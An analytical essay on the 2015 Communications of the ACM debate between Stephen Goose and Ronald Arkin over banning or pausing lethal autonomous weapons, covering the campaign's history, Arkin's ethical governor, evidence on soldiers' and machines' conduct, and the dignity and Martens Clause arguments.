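# The 2015 Goose–Arkin debate on banning killer robots in Communications of the ACM

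## How the 2015 exchange came about

In December 2015 *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, printed two short essays under the title "The Case for Banning Killer Robots" (pages 43–47). Stephen Goose, who ran the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch, wrote the Point. He wanted weapons that choose and attack their own targets to be banned by treaty before any army had them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the Counterpoint. He argued that such weapons might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and asked instead for a moratorium, which governments could later lift.

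According to his Human Rights Watch staff profile, *Stephen Goose*, Goose had a central part in three treaties banning weapons: the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. He also chaired the International Campaign to Ban Landmines from 1997, the year it received the Nobel Peace Prize. Arkin directed Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory and had long based his robot designs on ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural surroundings. He said that nothing he had studied, from frogs to wolves, depressed him as much as human behaviour on the battlefield. In 2009 he had published a book on armed robots, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems*.

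### The weapons and the rules

An autonomous weapon, as the term is used here, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Goose calls it a fully autonomous weapon, diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS, the abbreviation Arkin also uses), and campaigners call it a killer robot. A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition because a person still picks the target.

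International humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, and two of its rules come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. A machine might in principle satisfy distinction by classifying what its sensors detect, though farmers with rifles and fighters without uniforms make that hard. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the US Air Force itself has called proportionality "an inherently subjective determination".

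### From a report to the UN's agenda

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on fully autonomous weapons. In announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) acknowledged that these weapons did not yet exist but said many experts expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years. It already wanted a treaty because, Goose said, the more countries invest in a technology, the harder it becomes to persuade them to give it up.

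The Pentagon adopted its own policy, Directive 3000.09, that year. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the directive as generally limiting the US military, for up to ten years, to fully autonomous systems that deliver nonlethal force, unless senior officials waived the restriction. The organisation called this "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons" and considered it a positive step but not a permanent solution. The choice between a moratorium and a ban was therefore already under discussion three years before Goose and Arkin debated it in print.

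Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012. They launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), calls for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and through national laws. The campaign's demand was the same in 2015. The members gave four main reasons, all of which Goose repeats in his essay. Robots would lack the judgment that distinction and proportionality require. Nobody could say who would be legally responsible for an unlawful killing, a problem the campaigners call the accountability gap. One country's deployment could push others into an arms race. And leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may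 go to war more readily.

Goose told a reporter for IPS's *Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines* (2013) that he expected the new coalition to work much as the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns had. In those campaigns, a coalition of outside groups pressed governments until enough agreed to outlaw a whole category of weapon. The comparison is imperfect because landmines and cluster bombs had been killing civilians for decades by the time the treaties came, and campaigners could show diplomats the survivors. The ban on blinding lasers is the precedent for banning a weapon in advance, and Goose relies heavily on it.

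Governments picked the subject up fast. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in which he urged every state to adopt a moratorium. Several of the states that replied, the United States, Britain and France among them, preferred to take the matter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First UN meeting on killer robots* describes the CCW as an umbrella treaty, adopted in 1980, with five protocols on particular weapons and on the explosive remnants of war; Protocol IV is the one that banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong. The members decide by consensus, which means that a single objector can stop anything. None objected on 15 November 2013, when they agreed to hold a first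 meeting on autonomous weapons. (The rule has been less kind to the campaigners since: in November 2026, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the members again failed to open treaty negotiations.)

### Geneva, Austin, Geneva

The CCW's experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The fullest account is *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), by Mary Wareham, who was an interested party as the Campaign's coordinator. It gives attendance as 87 states on one page and 86 on another, either of which was a record for such a meeting. The organisers scheduled a debate on the first day between Arkin and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the Campaign's founding members. The two had been arguing since at least 2010.

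Arkin had for some time proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep an armed robot within the rules in narrowly bounded circumstances. In Geneva he called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain" and said a ban was premature, but that no one should deploy these weapons unless they can comply with international humanitarian law. Sharkey replied that decades of research and funding had produced no reliable way for a machine to apply the principle of distinction, and that no formula balances military advantage against civilian lives. He also worried about how different countries' devices would interact. By Wareham's account, silence followed until Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever built a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A few days before the meeting, in remarks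 to the BBC relayed by The Next Web (2014), Arkin had said "I support a moratorium", but not a ban "at this time", the position he would later defend in print.

Five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) called for a ban at that meeting. Many more backed the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because they didn't have to define it. The phrase refers to a still disputed standard for how much say a person must keep over targeting and the use of force. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that France and the United States thought it too early even to define the weapons.

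Goose and Arkin met on stage in Austin, Texas, on 29 January 2015 at AAAI-15, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) includes a photograph of them on either side of the moderator, Thomas Dietterich, the association's president, but no account of what anyone said. Human Rights Watch published Goose's remarks, and much of his December essay comes from them, often word for word. The reused material includes the passages on "compassionless robots" and the blinding-laser precedent, the argument that nobody has proved a technical fix either possible or impossible, and the closing appeal to treat the matter as "an issue of humanity for which we are all responsible".

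In Austin, Goose began with the moral objection, which he called "perhaps the most powerful", but he begins the essay with the arms race and the spread of the weapons, which he says many AI researchers have focused on. He dropped an American opinion poll and a flat prediction that a legally binding prohibition would come. In January he had also asked the association itself to oppose fully autonomous weapons; in December he addressed AI researchers at large. That same month, in Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues' *Who Speaks for AI?* (2015), Dietterich argued that where the association's members disagree, as they do over military AI, it should instead organise debates and set out the full range of positions fairly.

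The CCW's experts met again from 13 to 17 April 2015, this time with 90 countries attending. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, urged them to act soon and told them that autonomy was "straight-forward" to define. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, records that no state admitted to pursuing the weapons and that only the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined the states asking for a ban. Wareham also explains that the Campaign saw a treaty requiring meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban, with the prohibition restated as a duty. Not every state that liked the phrase would have agreed, and France found the phrase "too vague".

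### The open letter of 28 July 2015

A letter prompted the magazine to publish the exchange. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) reported that the letter was Russell's idea. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised it. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

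The Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that can "search for and eliminate people meeting certain pre-defined criteria". It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The letter describes autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades", compared with 20 to 30 years in the Human Rights Watch announcement.

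The signatories argue mainly that autonomous weapons would spread easily. If one major military power pushes ahead, they say, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". The need for rare and expensive materials slows the spread of nuclear weapons, but autonomous weapons need none, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom they would be ideal tools of assassination, repression and ethnic killing. The signatories also say that AI researchers do not want a public backlash against their field, just as chemists did not want one over chemical weapons.

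The signatories do not discuss distinction or proportionality. They fear a weapon that selectively kills one ethnic group, which would have to tell people apart rather well, so their fear is close to the reverse of Sharkey's. They mention the argument that replacing soldiers with robots could reduce casualties, but also the danger that it would make war easier to start, and then turn to the arms race as "the key question".

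The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) ends by asking for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It does not define "offensive". The natural reading is that the ban would exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles or aircraft. Some governments wanted that exception too. At the 2014 meeting, the Czech Republic had been willing to prohibit search-and-destroy machines with no human in the loop, but not air defences. The Campaign's own demand has no such qualifier, but Goose still signed. An early list of signatories, printed with a reprint of the text, includes him among the "other endorsers", with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky. The researchers on the list include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton.

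Sources give very different totals for the letter's signatures, partly because people kept signing it and partly because some writers count only the researchers. On the day of the announcement, CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported that over 1,000 researchers had signed. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700, plus more than 11,000 other people. The early list with Goose's name has 15,178 signatures, 2,274 of them from researchers. A later copy, also from the Future of Life Institute (2015), lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, for a total of 20,171. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The institute's own page now shows 34,378 signatures. Goose's "more than 1,000" and the magazine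 editor's "over 20,000", which appeared in the same issue, are therefore both correct.

### The two essays

The editor, computer scientist Moshe Vardi, presented the debate as a follow-up to the letter. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he described feeling "a deep sense of pessimism" on reading the letter and the essays. He found the notion of autonomy vague, and was equally sceptical of technology's ability to make war more humane and of attempts to ban technology from war. He still welcomed the debate. To his knowledge, computing researchers had never before publicly grappled with such an important issue.

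Goose argues that if one country acquires these weapons, others will follow, and repressive governments and armed groups will get them too. He thinks letting a machine decide who dies crosses a moral line and probably violates the Martens Clause, the treaty provision that protects people under "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. He doubts that robots will ever have the judgment international humanitarian law requires, and sees no clear way to hold a person responsible when robots kill unlawfully. He thinks these dangers together justify a treaty now, without waiting for proof that the technology must fail, because by then it will be too late to stop the weapons from spreading. He expects that combatants would ignore rules that merely limited the weapons to certain places or missions in the heat of battle. He would leave general research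 in AI and robotics alone, and ban only work on technology usable solely for these weapons or explicitly intended for them.

Arkin starts from the deaths of civilians in current wars, which he calls "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Soldiers under stress commit atrocities and make fatal mistakes, and he has little hope of reforming them. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. It feels no anger, and it may eventually have better sensors than a person and combine their data far faster. He expects it to behave better than a soldier, though not perfectly, and only under what he calls bounded morality, which means keeping to moral standards in the narrow situations it was designed for, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use such machines alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between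 states, where they are less likely to meet civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He argues that banning them in advance would give up a way of saving lives before anyone knows whether it works.

Though headed Point and Counterpoint, the two proposals overlap. Goose wants a treaty to require meaningful human control over every decision to target and kill. Arkin calls such control "something everyone wants" and would secure it with runtime overrides, which let a person step in while the machine is operating. Both would keep the weapons off the battlefield for now. Arkin's moratorium covers both development and deployment, though he wants research into ethical military robots to continue. Goose's halt would be permanent, while Arkin's would last at least until governments agree on what they are regulating and someone has determined whether the machines can spare civilians. If the machines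 cannot, he writes, he is "not averse to a ban".

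## Could autonomous weapons spare civilians better than soldiers do?

Arkin bases his humanitarian argument on a comparison with soldiers. Soldiers often break international humanitarian law, and he does not expect them to improve much because combat stress and the tempo of modern fighting will persist. A machine therefore has to clear what he calls, in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, an "unfortunate low bar".

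To support his claim about soldiers' conduct, Arkin cites a US Army survey from Iraq and a book by Hugo Slim on the killing of civilians in war.

### The army survey

The survey was the fourth by the army's Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) and the first to cover ethics. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. About 10% admitted hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. *Defense Department Releases Findings of Mental Health Assessment* (Wood, 2007) reports that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and fewer than half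 would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, told reporters that troops with such thoughts were not acting on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure she had just given.

These rates are bad, but they mostly don't measure what Arkin wants to prevent. The team counted theft, property damage and blows as mistreatment, but not killings, so the survey cannot show how many civilians American troops shot, or how many of those they shot by mistake. The answers were also self-reported, and the phrase "when it was not necessary" let respondents judge their own actions, so the true rates may well be higher.

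A bigger difficulty for Arkin is that his data on soldiers' conduct come from Iraq in 2006, a counterinsurgency, which is the kind of war he would keep his robots out of. The low standard he proposes that robots exceed therefore comes from a different kind of war than the one they would fight in.

Arkin's next claim, that soldiers won't improve much, has been put to something close to a direct test. In the winter of 2007–08, an American division in Iraq gave its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which leaders showed their own troops clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share admitting needless property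 damage fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The study had no control group, and soldiers fresh from an ethics class know which answers their officers want. But the second sample had seen more combat, the study's best predictor of misconduct, so its answers should have been worse. The training appears to have had a real effect, though its size is uncertain. Arkin is right that combat itself drives misconduct, but he treats soldiers' standard of conduct as more or less fixed, and an hour or so of cheap training seems to have raised it.

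### Six advantages and one airliner

Arkin lists several advantages a robot has over a soldier. It is indifferent to its own survival, has better sensors, processes data faster and doesn't get angry. It can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", a psychological trap explained below. In a team of soldiers and robots, it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations.

Several of these advantages do not require a machine that picks its own targets. Even Fleischman's *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* offers a good example of Arkin's point about self-protection. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO kept its pilots above 15,000 feet for their safety, and from that height some of them bombed a convoy of refugees they mistook for Serbian tanks. An unmanned aircraft could have flown lower for a better look, but a person could have piloted it remotely and still chosen the target. Soldiers'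 reluctance to report each other's violations leaves a real gap, but an unarmed robot with a camera could fill it. A robot's lack of anger is a more solid advantage, because anger and mistreatment were closely linked in the army's survey.

One reason is scenario fulfillment, which Arkin describes in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, as the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe and neglect or distort whatever contradicts it. He thinks it contributed to the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew believed that an Iranian fighter was descending to attack them, but the aircraft was an Airbus on a commercial flight to Dubai, climbing on a steady course and transmitting a civilian radio code.

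Accounts differ over what the ship's computers showed. Fleischman writes that Aegis, the system linking the ship's radars and weapons, seemed to mark the plane as a descending fighter. None of eighteen officers and sailors would question this, he says, though most of the crew were reading data that identified the flight correctly. He blames a software fault that gave the airliner a tracking label that had belonged, within the previous hour, to a friendly jet coming in to land. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the airliner's climb correctly and that crew members had misreported it.

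Arkin has a point if the Navy was right, because a program comparing successive altitudes would have found the plane rising, and fear would not have affected it. But if Fleischman was right, an autonomous system could have acted on the wrong track and fired with nobody there to object. Either way, people under pressure misread a computer or deferred to one. That is a problem for Arkin, because the human override he proposes would put a person in much the same position. The obvious remedy for the *Vincennes* is an alarm that warns the captain that the target is climbing and sending a civilian code, which doesn't require letting the ship fire by itself.

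### Bounded morality and the ethical governor

Arkin deals with the difficulty of battlefield judgment mainly by narrowing the robots' task, through bounded morality and other limits on where and how armies may use them. One of his example missions, guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, has a real counterpart in Korea. The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* describes a Samsung sentry robot there whose automatic mode can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously raise their hands. The robot hardly has to recognise combatants, because anyone in the zone who does not surrender counts as one.

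Some critics accept that giving autonomous weapons narrower tasks helps. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the usual criticisms fail to show that these weapons are inherently unable to tell legitimate targets from civilians, or that every constrained use would be unethical. But he thinks using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

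However, these limits also reduce the number of civilians the robots could save. In notes for The World, a public radio programme, Arkin wrote that he intended the machines for "total war scenarios" and not for places with high concentrations of civilians, "contrary to many of our current military involvements". Many of the deaths he finds unacceptable therefore happen where he would not send the robots. Room clearing is the best exception. A soldier bursting into a room has milliseconds to decide who is an enemy, while a robot can wait until someone shoots at it. If the robot fires only at those who have fired, it does not need to judge anyone's intentions, although it must still work out where the shots came from.

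Within these bounds, the ethical governor was supposed to veto unlawful fire. Arkin's laboratory designed it as an add-on between the robot's controller, which proposes an action, and its weapons. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. When the controller proposes a shot, the governor runs these tests:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software supplies a class for the target (combatant or noncombatant, say) and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ. If λ < τ, the robot holds its fire, though it may manoeuvre to get a better view.
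2. **Prohibitions.** The program checks the shot against forbidden conditions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Each is a logical formula, for example "target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark". One true formula is enough to stop the shot.
3. **Obligation.** At least one rule in the robot's current orders must positively require lethal force. The robot leaves alone a target that it merely could attack lawfully.
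4. **Proportionality.** Starting with the most effective weapon, the program searches the possible firing positions, discards those that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the lowest estimated carnage. If that is still too high for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. When it runs out of weapons, it does not fire.

If the governor vetoes a shot, it reports which constraint failed and the robot continues its mission. The default throughout is not to shoot, which is sensible.

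The laboratory built a prototype and demonstrated it in a simulator, which showed that a program can apply such rules once it has the facts, but not that a robot can get them. The designers stated as a major assumption that accurate identification, with a measure of its uncertainty, would become achievable despite the fog of war. The governor takes that identification as an input, but whether a robot can provide it is the central question in the dispute over distinction. The proportionality test has a similar limitation, because somebody has to decide how to put civilian deaths and military importance on scales that the program can compare.

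Eight years after his book, in the UNODA chapter, Arkin still called the governor a prototype. He said the field was in the "very early stages of basic research" and put possible battlefield use "a decade or two away". The other projects he surveyed were also modest. The US Naval Postgraduate School had an undersea vehicle search an area while staying out of forbidden regions, and researchers in Bristol tested an ethical control layer on two small humanoid robots. A forbidden region is easy to write as a rule, but Arkin noted that ethical laws and codes are often harder because they are abstract, use imprecise terms, and conflict in particular situations.

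Fleischman goes further and calls the governor's goal impossible. He relies on an argument by the philosophers Gerdes and Øhrstrøm that a formal system covering all moral reasoning would need a complete description of the situation, something like a God's-eye view. They allow that one might still formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context, which is all bounded morality requires. Fleischman answers that combat is too fluid to be such a context. His answer is convincing for a city but much less so for a fenced minefield. An incomplete description is also tolerable if the machine holds fire whenever something is missing, though it can do so only if it detects the gap.

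### Who counts as a target

In *Communications of the ACM*, Goose raises legal doubts about autonomous weapons. He asks whether robots could judge an individual's intentions, and notes that a slight change in the facts can alter whether an attack is proportionate. For example, a lawful strike on a parked lorry may become disproportionate if a school bus pulls up beside it.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, an American contributor supported the point about distinction by quoting Stuart Russell's remark that "'combatant' is not a visual category". People become targets through what they do, and the list of possible actions is open-ended. The contributor added that the technology of 2015 could at best recognise radar and heat signatures, shapes, and sensors on uniforms, which identify only one's own side. Arkin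 would accept most of this as a description of 2015. Uniformed armies are an easier problem, and he asks for a long research programme before anyone uses the weapons.

Arkin also tries to use Human Rights Watch's own record against it. He writes that the organisation considers precision-guided munitions in urban settings "a moral imperative", and that a similar imperative may apply to autonomous weapons because they may in effect be mobile precision-guided munitions. None of his eleven references is by Human Rights Watch. Speaking for the organisation in Austin, Goose said that greater autonomy can have "military, and even humanitarian, advantages" but that full autonomy is "a step too far". Human Rights Watch could therefore favour guided bombs and oppose fully autonomous weapons without contradicting itself.

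The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contributor identified a deeper fault in the analogy. A guided bomb lands precisely on a spot that a person has chosen, but an autonomous weapon chooses the spot itself, so the accuracy of guided bombs is no evidence that autonomous weapons would choose targets well. This objection doesn't apply to one part of Arkin's idea, his "smarter context-sensitive cruise missiles" that decide when not to fire. A missile that breaks off its attack when it detects a crowd could well save lives. But if a person chose the target and the missile can only call off the attack, it is not an autonomous weapon as Goose defines one.

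### Who sets the threshold

Vardi accepted that Arkin might "technically" be right about saving civilians, but doubted that anyone would build the weapons for that purpose. He thought military designers mainly pursue lethality and that protecting noncombatants would be "a minor goal at best". Those priorities would matter in setting the governor's threshold, τ. Raising τ spares more civilians but lets more enemies go, and lowering it does the reverse. Arkin told The World that the reduction in civilian deaths should come "without eroding mission performance", but that is not generally possible for a given quality of sensor. Commanders set τ before each operation, and a commander who is losing will want it low. Arkin can answer that this is a reason to regulate the threshold and to fund researchers who care about it.

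The magazine also printed a letter from Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo, with two objections. The first was that Arkin tacitly assumes benevolent users who cannot corrupt the weapon's "moral performance", and that the falsity of this assumption is itself a strong argument for a ban. Arkin's group had given some thought to tampering. Two people must give permission to change the governor's laws-of-war constraints, and Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, present a prototype "responsibility advisor" and consider what happens when operators override the system. These measures restrain operators in an army that wants to obey the law, but a dictator's defence ministry can give both permissions itself or leave the governor out. Arkin could reply that such a government may build killer robots even if a treaty bans them, but then the lives his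 robots save have to be weighed against the lives that government's robots take.

Østvold's second objection is stronger. Arkin's reasons, he wrote, apply equally to a simpler proposal, "autonomous safeguards on human-controlled weapons systems". Software that can block a robot's shot could also block a soldier's. Arkin partly concedes this, since his essay welcomes "ethical advisory systems for human warfighters". Full autonomy would then be needed only when a person cannot take part, because the enemy has jammed the radio link or events move too fast. Arkin mentions both in the UNODA chapter as pressures pushing armies towards autonomy, but they are military reasons. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator can hold fire, usually without harm to civilians, though the army loses a shot. To support the humanitarian argument, Arkin needs cases in which civilians would die even with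 the safeguards on, but would live if the machine chose for itself. Room clearing might be one, if a remote operator is too slow to see who fired, but his essay does not argue this.

Østvold also suggested that Arkin survey civilian victims of war crimes about whether they want such robots. Some might object to a machine deciding to kill, no matter how well it performed.

Robotistry's *A Few Thoughts on “Killer Robots”* finds it reasonable to learn what the benefits are before banning anything, but points out that Arkin imagines robots doing soldiers' work. Armies use autonomy partly to do things that were not possible before. On such missions there are no soldiers' results to compare with the robots', and any civilian deaths are additional. Opponents would also get better at disguising themselves as civilians, making them harder to identify.

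### Does doubting the robots mean doubting AI?

Arkin ends by challenging his colleagues. If AI researchers collectively declare that machines can never obey the law better than soldiers do, even in narrow missions, he will take them to mean that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable.

This argument is half right. Anyone who expects machines eventually to match people at every mental task must expect them to match soldiers at this one, and "never" is much harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2015. But the argument works only against people who say never, and Goose doesn't say that. He writes that there is "no way of predicting" what technology might produce many years from now. Someone can believe in AI and still doubt that a given weapon, with its particular sensors, will recognise an enemy who is trying to look like a farmer. Arkin makes a similar leap elsewhere when he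 asks whether it is so hard to believe that robots could treat us more humanely, since they are already faster and stronger than people and sometimes smarter, as at chess. Chess is a poor comparison because the program can see the whole board and both players agree on what counts as winning.

### Evidence from recent wars

Armies have since put AI into targeting on a large scale. Kirichenko (2025) reports that in Ukraine, AI has raised the strike accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50% to around 80%. He gives no sample or method, and a hit rate doesn't show how often the target was a civilian. One Ukrainian pilot he interviewed thinks AI should assist only after a person has identified the threat.

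A higher hit rate can protect bystanders because fewer drones miss their targets, but it can also kill more people targeted by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots mistakenly target civilians in 10 of every 100 attacks. At 40% accuracy, four of those ten attacks would hit the civilians, and at 80%, eight would.

Kirichenko relays a report that Israel's Lavender system identified up to 37,000 potential Hamas-linked targets in Gaza, which sped up airstrikes and contributed to significant civilian casualties. Lavender produced names but did not fire weapons, and the 37,000 figure comes with no error rate. The case is better evidence for Vardi's worry about what armies want from the technology than for any conclusion about how well machines judge. Kirichenko considers it an open question whether AI will reduce unintended casualties. His article does not give the number of civilians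 harmed per engagement by machines and by soldiers in comparable conditions, which Arkin's argument requires.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that the performance of modern targeting models can drop quickly in settings unlike their training data, sometimes because of differences a person would think irrelevant. A model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. One trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, and its users may not notice. This is a position paper with examples but no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen or whether soldiers make fewer. If a model in unfamiliar terrain misclassifies a civilian car as military with high certainty, λ exceeds τ and the shot passes the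 ethical governor's first test.

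## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill?

Goose would want to ban Arkin's robot even if it worked as Arkin hopes and killed fewer civilians than a soldier would, because some of his objections don't depend on how well the machine performs.

### Dignity, compassion and respect

In Communications of the ACM, Goose writes that many people think it is simply wrong to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. He adds that others have called it the ultimate attack on human dignity. He also calls compassion, which robots lack, "a key check on the killing of other human beings". He mostly reports these views without arguing for them, and in Austin he admitted that not everyone shares them.

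*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch (Goose's organisation) and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), gives the fuller reasoning. A person deciding whether to kill can apply principles and experience to a situation nobody foresaw, tends to feel the weight of the decision, and may feel enough empathy to stop. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what its loss means, so letting a machine choose who dies deprives the victim of dignity.

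The compassion argument depends on performance more than it first appears to. Compassion matters largely because it saves people, and Arkin can reply that fear and anger lead soldiers to kill, so a robot without emotions might spare more people overall. But his ethical governor vetoes only shots that break its rules or that its orders don't require. A soldier can also decline a shot that is both lawful and ordered, such as one at a terrified conscript, but the governor would not veto that shot.

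*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay by a member of Sharkey's International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), comes close to reversing Arkin's view of emotion. "Anger humanizes violence," the member writes, and its apparent absence is part of what makes killing by remote control so disturbing. The writer's main worry is political. A community that does its own killing feels the burden and can decide it has had enough, whereas machines might carry on a conflict for its own sake. The writer also concedes, as few campaigners do, that if the machines' poor discrimination were the central concern, it would suggest regulating them and deploying them slowly rather than banning them.

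Dignity is harder to define. Autonomous weapons don't understand the value of life, but neither do bombs. If autonomous weapons offend dignity in some special way, it must be because no person decided on each particular death, and anyone making this argument has to explain why that matters so much.

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow tries to explain why it might be wrong to let a machine decide to kill. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to a person intentionally should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Sparrow thinks attackers owe their enemies at least an acknowledgement of what makes them legitimate targets. He argues that an autonomous weapon prevents this because, in a fundamental sense, nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

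A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and respect*, calls the distinction between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. Artillery seems to support this, since a gunner who shells a map reference acknowledges nobody in particular, yet few people think shelling enemy troops is wrong for that reason. Sparrow could answer that someone chose when and where to fire the shell, but someone also chooses when and where to release an autonomous weapon. The reply adds that respect, as people ordinarily understand it, allows sending autonomous weapons if sending soldiers would be permissible and the weapons would kill fewer civilians. This argument is less damaging, since Sparrow is concerned with what attackers owe to enemy combatants. At most, it shows that respect for civilians can outweigh that obligation. Sparrow grants that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is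 weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a prohibition.

A later article in Communications of the ACM notes, however, that some people see certain uses of the weapons as morally acceptable or even obligatory because they can save the lives of one's own soldiers. It also concedes the campaigners' point that lowering the risk to soldiers makes wars easier to start.

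The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a narrower ban than Goose does. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The dignity argument supports this proposal better than it supports a general ban, because shooting down an incoming missile doesn't violate anyone's dignity. The proposal would still rule out room clearing and countersniper work, two of the missions Arkin most wants robots for.

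### From revulsion to law

Goose bases a legal argument on these moral reactions, using the Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention and appeals to humanity and public conscience. He says most people he meets have a "visceral negative reaction" to fully autonomous weapons, and he takes this as evidence about public conscience. He concludes that the weapons would probably fail both standards.

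Critics dispute whether the clause applies at all. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) quotes them calling it "merely a failsafe mechanism" for gaps in the law, which they think are rare. The organisation replies that there is a gap here, since no existing rule specifically addresses these weapons. No rule does, but distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, including future ones. Whether a general rule covers a new case is a matter of interpretation, and the clause doesn't explain how to decide.

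The "principles of humanity" are no easier to apply. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic follow the Red Cross in saying that humanity requires compassion and an ability to protect. A machine can't feel compassion, but Arkin wants his robots to protect civilians.

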